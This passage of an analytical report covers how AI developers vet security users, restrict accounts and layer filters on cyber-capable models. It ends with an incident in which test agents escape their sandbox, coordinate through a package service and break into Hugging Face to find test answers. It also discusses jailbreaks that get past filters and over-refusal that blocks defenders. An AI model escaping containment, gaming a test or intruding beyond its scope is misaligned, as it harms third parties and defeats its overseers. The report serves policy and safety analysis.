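| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | All Red organisations |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Red organisations with separate approval for this model |

Blue users therefore have to choose between GPT-6.2 Astra with the same safeguards as the public and a less capable model that refuses fewer security requests. TechRadar describes Red as having "almost no safeguards", but OpenAI states that Daybreak does not remove all safeguards or refusals, and some requests stay blocked even in Red.

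Since 6 October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers instead of one. All three give access to the same models (Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5), but they differ in which security requests the safeguards block.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, and sorting and confirming reported flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit; individual approval covers one person |
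| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, and development of exploits and other attack tools | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 |

Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. Operating such a system does not by itself qualify a team for this tier, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to need only Defense Access. For current models, members of Project Glasswing move into Specialized Access without a new review. Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which make a system unavailable), physical damage, extortion and election interference.

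An attacker wrongly approved for Daybreak Blue still cannot use OpenAI's specialised models, but one wrongly approved for Defense Access can use the same Mythos models as a team that tests power grids. Anthropic therefore relies more heavily on the blocks that remain. In return, ordinary defenders can use Anthropic's most capable security models without qualifying as professional attackers.

Google also gave defenders and the public access at different times. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* introduced Fairwind, a programme for selected cloud customers, government agencies and security partners. Its priorities include governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services. Each partner may give access only to its internal security teams.

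Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Google's new general model on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon*. A select group in Fairwind was to get it first (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Developers, businesses and consumers had to wait (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). General release followed on 13 October, when Google also announced that it was expanding Fairwind to hundreds more partners (*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model*, 2026).

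The head start lasted 13 days. That was long enough to find flaws, and Google said Argon had found a critical one in software that hospitals use worldwide. But 13 days was probably too little time for every hospital to install a fix. After general release, the defenders' main advantage was access without guardrails.

### The part governments play

Government agencies use these models, test them and help decide who else may have them. In April, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 US federal security staff. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers. OpenAI and Anthropic were also working with agencies to decide who would get access. OpenAI gave the model to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and to Britain's AISI so they could test its capabilities and safeguards.

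In June, the US government went further and asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The request came from the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Quartz (2026) reported that 20 partners would get access, and described a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving customers one by one.

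OpenAI publicly described a smaller role for the government. Fortune (2026) quoted the company as saying it was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", and reported that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary. If OpenAI only shared the names, it still chose the customers, whereas approval of each customer would have given the government a veto. Altman's memo and Axios' source both suggest a veto, although the public knows of both only through news reports.

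OpenAI complied, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that the company objected to making such a process "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from defenders and from partners abroad. The limited preview began on 26 June, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported a broad release on 9 July.

Anthropic had less choice over who got access. Fortune reported that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company cut off foreign access to two of its top models. Anthropic disputed the order but took the models offline. It described the order as a directive to suspend "all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5". Also in June, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access to powerful models.

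Anthropic also works with the US government to review every new application for Specialized Access, its highest tier, including applications from abroad. A foreign electricity company that wants to use Mythos to test its grid at this level must therefore accept the US government's involvement.

### Head starts and kingmakers

The argument for giving defenders access first is that they can find and repair flaws before attackers have the same help. Anthropic predicted in June that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, calls favouring defenders in this way differential access. Its 2025 report *Asymmetry by Design* proposed promoting wide access for lower-risk capabilities and denying access by default for the most dangerous ones, with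 other approaches in between. Even under the strictest approach, it recommended that developers find ways to help trusted defenders.

A head start is useful only if defenders can repair flaws about as fast as the model finds them. Anthropic acknowledged that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to confirming, disclosing and patching them. If partners build up a backlog of unrepaired flaws, attackers with a later model may find the same ones. This is a reason to give early access to software makers, which can repair their own code, and to support the volunteers who maintain open-source projects.

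Critics of gating object that it lets AI laboratories influence which companies succeed. A company with early access can secure its products sooner and sell better security services while its competitors wait for approval. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) gives this worry some support. It lists 17 organisations that signed up early, of which eight were banks or investment firms and all were based in the United States. However, the list does not show whom OpenAI turned away.

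Small firms also find the entry requirements harder to meet. A large bank probably already has security certificates, background checks and a dedicated testing team, while a new firm may have none of these. Anthropic's alternative route for small testing firms helps, but it is not open to firms less than a year old, however skilled their staff are.

OpenAI's main reply is that objective checks can admit many more defenders than a hand-picked list. This is a good reply for Daybreak Blue, which individuals can join, but a weaker one for GPT-6 Cyber, which needs two approvals beyond the public service. OpenAI is also interested in how much an applicant would strengthen the wider field, and assessing that takes judgement. Some judgement may be unavoidable, since an identity check cannot establish whether a company needs to build exploits.

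Both companies are also trying to reach defenders who could not qualify or pay on their own. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme that puts its models into the products and services of approved security companies. A small hospital could then benefit without employing its own specialists. The programme spreads protection more widely but may strengthen the approved companies' position. OpenAI has also offered $1 billion in credits for defenders. Its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites applications from nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure, but OpenAI does not promise them funding or access.

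Anthropic has responded by widening access in stages. It added organisations in more than 15 countries in June, said it intended to reach many more, and now lets individuals apply. It also argued in June that it could not yet release Mythos-level capabilities to everyone, because no developer it knew of had strong enough safeguards. Foreign defenders still face obstacles that a better application cannot remove, because Anthropic considers the legal environment an applicant operates in and the US government can restrict exports.

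Software repairs reduce the unfairness, because when an approved company finds a flaw in a browser, everyone who installs the update benefits. They do less for an organisation that depends on custom software or has misconfigured its own network, since no outside vendor will find those problems for it. It is hard to judge from the programmes' totals how many such organisations they leave out. OpenAI's 2,000 approvals could include many small foreign defenders or very few. To settle this, the company would need to publish its approvals and refusals by organisation size and country.

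## Tying access to authorised targets, accounts and networks

Vetting shows a developer who a user is, but not which systems that user may attack. Permission comes from each system's owner, usually covers a single test, and depends on the target, the action and the date. A respected security firm has no right to break into a bank that hasn't hired it, or to keep testing a client's systems after the agreed test ends. To narrow this gap, OpenAI and Anthropic attach further conditions to approved accounts, but most of these control who can reach the model and from where, and very few concern the system under attack.

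### How penetration testers get permission

Before human testers start, the system's owner signs a contract or letter authorising the test, usually with a document called the rules of engagement. This document lists the targets, often down to individual domains and network addresses, and any systems the testers must leave alone. It also sets start and end dates and names a contact on each side, so the owner's staff can ask whether an alarm came from the test and the testers can report at once if something breaks.

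Someone with authority over the systems has to sign the authorisation. More than one person may have to sign, because a company that rents its servers may also need the hosting provider's consent. The dates matter because the same activity a week after the authorised period could be a real attack.

These arrangements depend on testers who know the client and can stop to ask when something is unclear. A model has only the information that the user and its tools supply, and even a signed letter could be forged.

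### A live target with no proof of ownership

OpenAI's React demonstration from May 2026 shows how little information a model may have when deciding whether to help. With vetted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit it had refused to write by default, but of the models OpenAI tried, only GPT-5.5-Cyber went on to build a tool for attacking a live target.

The request for the live test gave only a placeholder web domain, with no evidence of who owned it and no letter of authorisation, dates or list of permitted actions. GPT-5.5-Cyber's tool was also designed to draw up its own list of targets from the domain. A company's domain can lead to machines that another business runs, so even an honest user who entered their employer's domain might end up attacking a system outside the authorised scope.

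In the demonstration, GPT-5.5-Cyber attacked only a local test server, so nobody's system was at risk. OpenAI had also restricted the model to vetted defenders, who may have agreed separately on what they would test. But if an approved user had entered a competitor's domain instead, the model would have received the same kind of request.

OpenAI's onboarding guide now includes the request for a React exploit from the first half of the demonstration, so that new enterprise customers can confirm that their access works. The guide describes the request as an authorised, local-only test. It advises customers to begin real work with a narrow defensive task and to name a person who will review the results.

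### Conditions on the account

The table shows the conditions that the two companies had published by early December 2026.

| Condition | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | Hardware key for individuals; enforced single sign-on for Daybreak Red organisations | In force for the upper two tiers; starts on 15 December for Defense Access |
| Network limits | By default, API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from approved addresses | Organisations in the upper two tiers attest that they control outbound traffic |
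| Activation by an administrator | Required for organisations | Required on Enterprise and API accounts; automatic on individual and Team plans |
| Data retention | Up to 30 days by default; zero retention needs separate approval | Required, with exemptions for some organisations |
| Statement of permission | Users agree to test only systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test | In-house and government red teams confirm that each test has advance authorisation |
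| Proof of control over the target's domain | Not a published condition | Not a published condition |
| Resale and use for customers | Prohibited under ordinary Daybreak access; separate partner programme | Separate approval for each service or product |

**Login.** A phishing-resistant login works only with the genuine site, so a fake login page collects nothing that a thief can use. OpenAI does not accept a passkey that syncs between devices in place of an individual's hardware key. It also turns off password login and sign-in codes sent by email or text message. The FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* argues that a hardware key makes accounts harder to compromise and resell, though the alliance exists to promote this technology.

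A key also protects accounts that should never have been approved. In August, OpenAI acknowledged a technical fault in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue access from the people affected. Login controls also can't stop an approved user from choosing the wrong target.

Programs often sign in with an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who copies it. To limit the damage from a copied key, Anthropic accepts only keys that expire within seven days in Defense Access, and from 15 December it will accept none. In its developer console, Anthropic already requires the upper two tiers to turn API keys off. Programs can instead prove their identity to obtain short-lived credentials.

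**Networks.** OpenAI's rule for GPT-6 Cyber allows requests only from listed addresses, so a stolen key won't work from any other address. The rule doesn't limit which systems someone inside the approved network can attack.

Anthropic's condition instead concerns outbound controls, which restrict the addresses an organisation's computers can contact. A security team could use them to let its testing machines reach only the client's systems. This is the closest either company's account rules come to limiting targets. However, the customer configures the controls, and Anthropic's published conditions do not specify which addresses they must block.

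An organisation's administrators can turn on Daybreak for chosen users or API projects, but not for the default project. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, must then switch it on themselves. If a program's request to GPT-6.1 Terra does not name an access tier, OpenAI applies standard safeguards, whereas earlier models used the highest tier available.

Anthropic's console keeps a workspace inactive until its settings meet the requirements. In the upper two tiers, it counts every organisation administrator towards the user limit. If an organisation exceeds that limit, all its workspaces lose access until it complies again. These controls prevent a lot of accidental use, particularly by customer-facing products that share an account with the security team, but they cannot verify that an approved project is testing the right company.

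Some of these conditions are also much easier to check than others. A console can detect that API keys are off, but Anthropic relies on the organisation to attest that it controls staff devices.

### Permission and proof of ownership

In August, OpenAI listed "legal attestations" among its access controls. Users must accept a Cyber Abuse Policy that prohibits dual-use work that lacks proper authorisation or goes beyond what the owner authorised. Such attestations, like the advance confirmation that Anthropic requires from in-house red teams, don't prevent users from making false statements, but they make the rules clear to honest users and give the developer grounds to remove dishonest ones.

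The supporting evidence is mostly about the tester. A small testing firm's proof of recent client work is good evidence that a client once hired it, but contains no information about its next target. Specialized Access has a stronger requirement. An applicant must show that it has authority to test the relevant type of system, such as a power grid, but this still doesn't involve checking each test.

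OpenAI handles disputed refusals in a similar way. A user who believes a safeguard has wrongly blocked authorised work can contact support and state whether they own the systems or have permission to test them. But OpenAI tells users not to send exploit targets or confidential third-party data unless it asks for them. This protects clients, but also means support staff will often have only the user's word that the work is authorised.

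A technical check could replace part of that trust. Companies that issue security certificates for websites routinely ask applicants to prove they control a site by placing a code on it or in the domain's public records. An AI developer could ask for the same proof before its model attacked a live website. In the React example, this would have stopped a user who typed in a stranger's domain.

Anthropic already uses a similar check for another purpose. Customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services must run a command or complete a set-up step to show that they administer the cloud account. This confirms where the customer runs Claude, but it doesn't confirm which systems they are authorised to attack from there.

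Asking users to prove they control a domain would leave large gaps. Office networks, phones and factory equipment often have no public domain. An intruder who had taken over a website could place the verification code on it, and so could a contractor who maintains the site but has no right to authorise an attack on it. The check would also have to cover every target the model works on, since a user could prove control of one site and then direct the model at another. Bug bounties are an easier case, because the company that offers the rewards publishes which systems researchers may test.

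For now, the customer defines the scope. OpenAI advises Daybreak users to list the authorised systems and actions and to enforce the list with permission settings in Codex. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to keep to the scope a researcher sets. If the researcher has no right to set that scope, even a model that follows it perfectly will attack someone without permission. In May, OpenAI named better "approved-use scoping" as one condition for wider access, but it did not commit to verifying ownership.

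### Resale and cloud platforms

If approved customers could resell access, people the developer had never vetted could use the model on targets the developer didn't know about. OpenAI therefore prohibits Daybreak customers from reselling their access, submitting other people's requests to the models or building the models into products for outside users. The ban covers access to the models, but it cannot bring back an exploit that an approved user has already shared.

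OpenAI's rules are unclear about consultancies that test clients' networks. OpenAI's overview of Daybreak allows users to test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorisation. However, its enterprise guide excludes "externally offered security services" from internal use, and OpenAI directs customer-facing work to a separate partner programme. A consultancy would be wise to get its position confirmed in writing.

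*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to the model, which is why Anthropic approves only products that customers cannot prompt. If a product returns only a patch or a security alert, its users have fewer ways to harm a system they don't own. Some risk remains, because a suggested patch for someone else's code can reveal where an unrepaired flaw is.

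Cloud platforms add another company between the developer and the user. OpenAI offers Daybreak through Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models from several developers, but customers still need OpenAI's approval. An earlier version of Anthropic's verification programme, described in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, was not available on Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. The programme now covers Google's platform if the customer turns on data sharing with Anthropic.

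By default, Anthropic's programme requires human review of requests that automated systems have flagged, but Bedrock does not yet support this review. For now, only organisations with an exemption from data retention can use the programme on Bedrock.

### Keeping logs and protecting clients' secrets

Stored logs can reveal misuse that no single request shows. Someone approved to protect one company might probe the systems of forty others, and every session could look like an ordinary test. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists espionage and data extortion campaigns as examples of misuse visible only across many requests. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from Mythos-class models for 30 days. Its staff cannot read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open material that automated systems flag, and a tamper-proof log records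 each time they do.

Security teams have good reason to object to AI developers keeping records of their work. The record of a penetration test may contain a client's source code, passwords and a working route into its network through a flaw that may not have been fixed yet. A copy held by an AI developer gives thieves another place to steal it from. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argued that compulsory retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations and their promises to the people they serve.

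Anthropic heard similar objections when it consulted more than 100 customers. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, companies that add a new data supplier may have to notify all their own customers and update contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Anthropic still said that checking each request and discarding it immediately was not enough. It had seen attackers use credentials stolen from enterprise customers, which is hard to detect without a record of normal traffic.

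OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed less about data retention than Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) suggested in August, when it presented them as opposites. OpenAI also accepts that some serious risks appear only across several interactions. It keeps logs for up to 30 days by default, and Daybreak approval does not include zero retention. The companies disagreed mainly about customers who need an exception.

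Both companies have since moved towards storage that the customer controls. With OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, automated systems look for patterns across related requests without showing the content to OpenAI's staff. Daybreak API projects with zero retention now generally have to use it. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would keep the data in the customer's own cloud account, but the system was not yet generally available in October. Until it is, organisations with an exemption can use the verification programme without retention only for internal work, so a testing firm cannot rely on the exemption when it handles clients' secrets.

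The two systems differ in who learns about a suspicious pattern. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert and can restrict the account, while the customer gets the full details. OpenAI also reserves the right to keep and read a particular customer's flagged content when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm. It must first notify the customer in writing, which would also warn a hostile customer.

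Anthropic's alerts go to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that nobody at Anthropic reads them, so the customer needs staff to read them. That should work well if someone steals a bank employee's account, since the bank wants to catch the thief and knows what its employees normally do. It offers much less protection if the customer is the attacker, because the alert goes to the organisation that caused it.

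## Blocking and monitoring requests

Vetting and account rules determine who can send requests to a model. Developers then apply several layers of safeguards to those requests, so that one may stop what another misses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* calls this "defense in depth". The layers use different information. A model's refusals depend on the current conversation, while a review of an account can draw on all its activity over several weeks.

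### One request through the layers

Suppose a user without special approval asks GPT-5.6 Sol to combine two browser flaws into one working exploit. OpenAI reserves this kind of work for vetted users, so any of the layers should block the request.

OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests that break its safety policy, so the model itself may block a request. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added simulated tasks based on real security work, in which the model has to both act and answer safely. An agent that can run commands could do damage partway through a job and still finish with a harmless-looking message.

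Refusal training is not reliable enough to use alone. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks with all other safeguards switched off. Sol refused 59.0% of them and Astra refused 91.5%. These figures understate how well the models do in ordinary use, because OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts to get past earlier GPT models.

A separate system scans the messages in every conversation. Its first stage is a fast classifier that only identifies the topic, so a question about patching a server could trigger it as easily as a request for an exploit. Anything it flags goes to a second, slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This model compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk category, so it should block the exploit but allow an answer to the patching question.

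With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces text. When a classifier detects a pattern that suggests harmful content may be coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms that the content is harmful, the answer ends. Otherwise the text resumes, so a false alarm that the check corrects only delays the answer.

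Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each one. It built them for Sol and for Terra, the mid-priced model in the family, but GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest, launched without them and relied on the text filters.

A blocked user may still get an answer from a weaker model. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI offers to retry the prompt on a less capable model. The safeguards in Claude Fable 5, the general-release model Anthropic launched in June 2026, sent some requests to a weaker model. This is a sensible compromise for ambiguous requests, because an honest user gets some help and an attacker gets no more than the weaker model can provide. But a weaker model can still be dangerous. OpenAI rated even Luna High for cybersecurity, so a fallback within the GPT-5.6 family still needs its own filters.

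### What stays blocked, and for whom

Anthropic prohibits some security uses, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, at every tier of approval, and opens dual-use work to approved users. The bans also hinder defenders, because companies sometimes commission a denial-of-service test to find out whether their own website would survive an attack.

Anthropic lets every user do some defensive work without approval. They can review code for security problems, look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, patch known flaws, sort security alerts and do threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system). But Anthropic's classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or attempts to confirm that an exploit works. Users with Defense Access can do much of that work.

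OpenAI also distinguishes malicious from dual-use work, but its dual-use rules depend heavily on scale and autonomy. An ordinary user may ask a model to help with a human-led search for vulnerabilities. If an agent runs a similar search at scale, the filters should block it unless the user has trusted access. The table combines these rules with the work OpenAI assigns to its two Daybreak tiers.

| User | Work OpenAI allows | What stays blocked |
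|---|---|---|
| Account assessed as higher risk (Astra) | Security help that carries little risk of misuse | Most of the dual-use work that ordinary users can do |
| Ordinary account | Security education, debugging, searches for vulnerabilities led by a person, and automation of a company's security operations | Malicious uses such as spreading advanced malware; large-scale vulnerability research by agents; chained exploits |
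| Daybreak Blue | Also confirming vulnerabilities, analysing malware and testing patches | The highest-risk kinds of help; the model may also refuse other highly dual-use requests |
| Daybreak Red | Also penetration testing, exploit development and controlled vulnerability research | Malicious or unauthorised work, and other activity that OpenAI considers high-risk |

The rule for higher-risk accounts was new with Astra. OpenAI trained the model with a stricter refusal boundary that the company can switch on for particular accounts. This lets it give a suspicious user less help than other users without banning them.

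In OpenAI's tests of useful defensive work, Sol under standard safeguards completed 5% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 90%. Astra went from 2.4% to 92%. On requests for help with red teaming, Sol rose from 8% to 66% and Astra from 7.4% to 76.9%. With Daybreak Blue, both models completed every task that involved finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities.

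By contrast, Daybreak Blue barely raised Sol's completion rate on OpenAI's test of more advanced requests. Astra with Daybreak Blue completed only 3.5% of them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed nearly all. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* notes that Daybreak Blue removes the filters around Sol, but the model can still refuse. The filters were therefore stopping most of Sol's proof-of-concept exploits, while the model's training was stopping the advanced requests.

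The test results for Astra also reflect more access than customers with only Blue approval had by early December. Those customers would probably get more help with proof-of-concept exploits from Sol, an older and less capable model, than from Astra.

### How much the filters catch

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6's two-stage monitoring system caught 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity examples in a test set, compared with 94.8% for biology. The examples included borderline cases from real use, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic cases of behaviour not yet seen in practice. OpenAI chose difficult examples, so 80.6% is not an estimate of the share of real attacks that the system stops. The catch rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, which OpenAI did not publish alongside it, because a filter could catch every attack by blocking everything.

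The breakdown shows that adding a second check can help only a little. The system caught 74.9% of cybersecurity cases when it examined prompts and 79.8% when it examined the model's output. If the two checks had failed independently, together they would have caught about 95% of cases (missing 0.251 × 0.202, or about 5%). If the overall figure of 80.6% counts cases caught at either point, using both checks was only 0.8 percentage points better than checking the output alone, so the two checks evidently miss many of the same conversations.

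In biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together. In cybersecurity too, a second filter trained on examples similar to the first filter's may add little protection, even if it scores well when tested alone.

Different kinds of safeguard can still make up for each other's failures. OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests without being redesigned, and tested the best one on CyberGym, the benchmark of known vulnerabilities. With blocking switched off, Sol succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as its 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the success rate was 10.0%, because the other safeguards stopped most of what the model's refusals let through. The rate fell to zero after OpenAI made further changes, but only for that jailbreak, and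 outside testers found others.

OpenAI also said that Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. This shows that the company became much stricter, but not how much more harm it prevented, since some of the extra blocks must have stopped legitimate work. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards inconvenienced harmless users, and offered the retry on weaker models partly for that reason.

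Biology provides a rare example of both numbers being published together. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested how OpenAI's safeguarded models handled requests they should refuse and requests they should answer.

| Model with safeguards | Harmful biology requests refused | Harmless biology requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% |

Astra refused a quarter more of the harmful requests than Sol but nearly five times as many of the harmless ones. These rates can't be applied to cybersecurity, where harmful and harmless requests look even more alike, but they show the kind of trade-off a developer faces when it makes its safeguards stricter.

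### Why most alerts are false

When attacks are rare, even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can flag far more harmless sessions than malicious ones. Suppose a developer handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are malicious, and its filter catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. The filter would flag 95 malicious sessions and about 5,000 harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but any filter that searches a large amount of traffic for something rare can have this problem.

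| Session | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate | About 5,000 | About 994,900 | 999,900 |

The filter produces about 5,095 alerts, of which only 95, or 1.9%, are real. Catching all 100 attacks would raise that share only to just under 2%. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would help much more, because there would be about 500 false alerts and 16% of all alerts would be real.

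Automatically blocking every flagged session interrupts about 53 legitimate users for each attacker the developer stops. That may be acceptable when the interruption is a short pause or a switch to a weaker model. A flag alone would be a very poor basis for closing accounts, because almost everyone who lost access would be innocent.

Sending every alert to a person is also impractical. At ten minutes each, 5,095 alerts would take about 850 hours to review. If the million sessions took place in one day, the developer would need more than 100 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Reviewers who see 50 false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss alerts too quickly.

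A second automated check can make the reviewers' workload manageable. Suppose it clears 98% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the real ones. That leaves about 100 false alerts and 86 real ones, which reviewers could check in 31 hours, but the developer would miss about 14 malicious sessions instead of five. OpenAI's two-stage monitor has a similar structure, in which a fast classifier selects conversations for a slower model to judge.

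### Reviewing whole accounts

Account review is meant to detect misuse that no single session reveals. Someone might ask a model to map a company's network in one session, explain an error message in another and adapt a published exploit in a third.

Investigating accounts rather than single sessions can also greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the million sessions in the example came from 100,000 accounts with ten sessions each, and ten of those accounts produced all 100 malicious sessions. If the developer investigated only accounts with at least three flagged sessions, it would almost certainly find all ten attackers. If false alarms occurred at random, it would also investigate only one or two innocent accounts, instead of about 5,000 innocent sessions.

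In practice, some legitimate users trigger more false alarms than others. A penetration tester may trigger the filter every working day, so the innocent accounts that reach the threshold will tend to belong to security professionals. An attacker who opens a new account for every few requests may never reach the threshold. Identity checks make new accounts harder to obtain, and a reviewer can look for other links between accounts.

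When an account crosses one of OpenAI's risk thresholds, the company may start a deeper automated review and, in some cases, have a person examine the account. Risk signals include repeated attempts to chain exploits or search for vulnerabilities at scale. OpenAI can act against dual-use work that shows signs of malicious intent or a gradual move towards harmful results, even when no single request would justify action.

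OpenAI can respond by monitoring the account more closely, applying stricter blocking, restricting access to the riskiest capabilities or inviting the user to apply for trusted access. In more serious cases, it suspends or bans the account. Inviting users to apply is useful because a penetration tester and an intruder may have set off the same alerts, and vetting lets the tester explain the activity.

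A business that builds an application on OpenAI's models may have thousands of users behind one account. Banning the account because of one user would cut off everyone else. OpenAI therefore lets businesses attach a safety identifier to each user's requests, so it can act against that user alone. This works only if the business adds the identifiers and gives each user a different one.

Anthropic combines automated flags with human review and can narrow or withdraw an organisation's access. Review is difficult at this level because an approved team's ordinary work may consist almost entirely of activity that would look suspicious from anyone else. Reviewers need to know what the team has permission to do, and the model's logs may not contain that information.

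### When the filters stop defenders

Many defenders complained during 2026 that leading models refused too much of their work. For example, an analyst who finds a suspicious program on a hospital's computers needs to know what it does and how to remove it. To explain this, a model has to examine working malicious code, and its answer could also help someone improve the malware. Anthropic's classifiers may interrupt malware analysis on its general models.

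*Pentest Tests*, by the security tester raesene, compared 22 models on penetration-testing tasks. One task involved an etcd database left open without a password. Such databases often hold the configuration and secrets of a company's cloud systems. Claude Fable 5 refused the task and a block stopped GPT-5.5, while the older Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 both exploited the database. raesene also recorded a qualified success for a version of Qwen 3.6 that ran on a local machine, where no developer could filter the requests. These results show how strict safeguards can push a defender towards an older or less closely monitored model, and an attacker can make the same switch. A single scenario can't establish how often any of these models refuses.

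Long tasks probably make the problem worse. An agent looking for a vulnerability may exchange hundreds of messages with its tools, and each one could trigger a false alarm. If a filter wrongly blocked 0.1% of messages, and the errors were independent, a 200-message task would have an 18% chance of being interrupted. A defender could lose hours of work even if the filter made almost no errors when OpenAI or Anthropic tested it on single messages.

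Both developers' main remedy is to loosen the filters for approved users. OpenAI's figures for Daybreak Blue suggest this works well for confirming flaws and testing patches. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" in a field where so much work is dual-use, and gives this as a reason for expanding trusted access. It hopes to make its safeguards more precise over time, so that vetted users can do more while the remaining protections stay in place.

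However, approval takes time. A wait of a few days may not matter for a planned project, but it is too long for an analyst who has just discovered an intruder. Organisations that expect to need this help have good reason to apply before an emergency. Others can use the weaker models or conventional tools while they wait.

Approved users can still have requests refused. Anthropic tells those who are blocked to check that their administrator has given them access, that they are in the right workspace and that their tier covers the activity. OpenAI lets users dispute a refusal through its support team. These steps can fix a missing permission or a mistaken block, but they won't change what a model has learned to refuse. Users need a more permissive model or a different tool for those requests.

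Wrongly flagged users can also find it hard to recover. If OpenAI moves a penetration tester's account to the stricter boundary, Astra will refuse most of the dual-use requests it would accept from an ordinary customer. The tester may then rephrase the requests and try again, which could look like an attempt to get around the safeguards. The tester may lose the account if a reviewer treats these attempts as evidence of an attack, or be offered trusted access if the reviewer sees them as a sign of over-blocking.

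## Keeping the model within its authorised scope

An honest, approved user can still end up responsible for an attack on a stranger's computers. The user might give an AI agent a target they have permission to test, and the agent might get stuck and break into another system that could help it finish. Vetting can't prevent this, because the user has done nothing wrong. When OpenAI set out the protections GPT-6 Astra needed, it named two routes to severe harm: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised action by itself.

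### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the AI hosting company, during a routine run of the exploit-writing test ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were looking for answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face might have them.

An internal research model carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. As in its other capability tests, OpenAI had switched off the usual filters, so it relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran inside its research network.

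OpenAI had several warnings. In May, agents began using the package service to leave each other notes, such as "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the end of the month, some had used the service to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI had noticed. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use knocked the service offline. OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. It closed the routes it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company believed it had fixed the problem.

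The table follows OpenAI's chronology from that point.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shares them with other agents |
| 11 to 13 | Agents run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and download four private code repositories |
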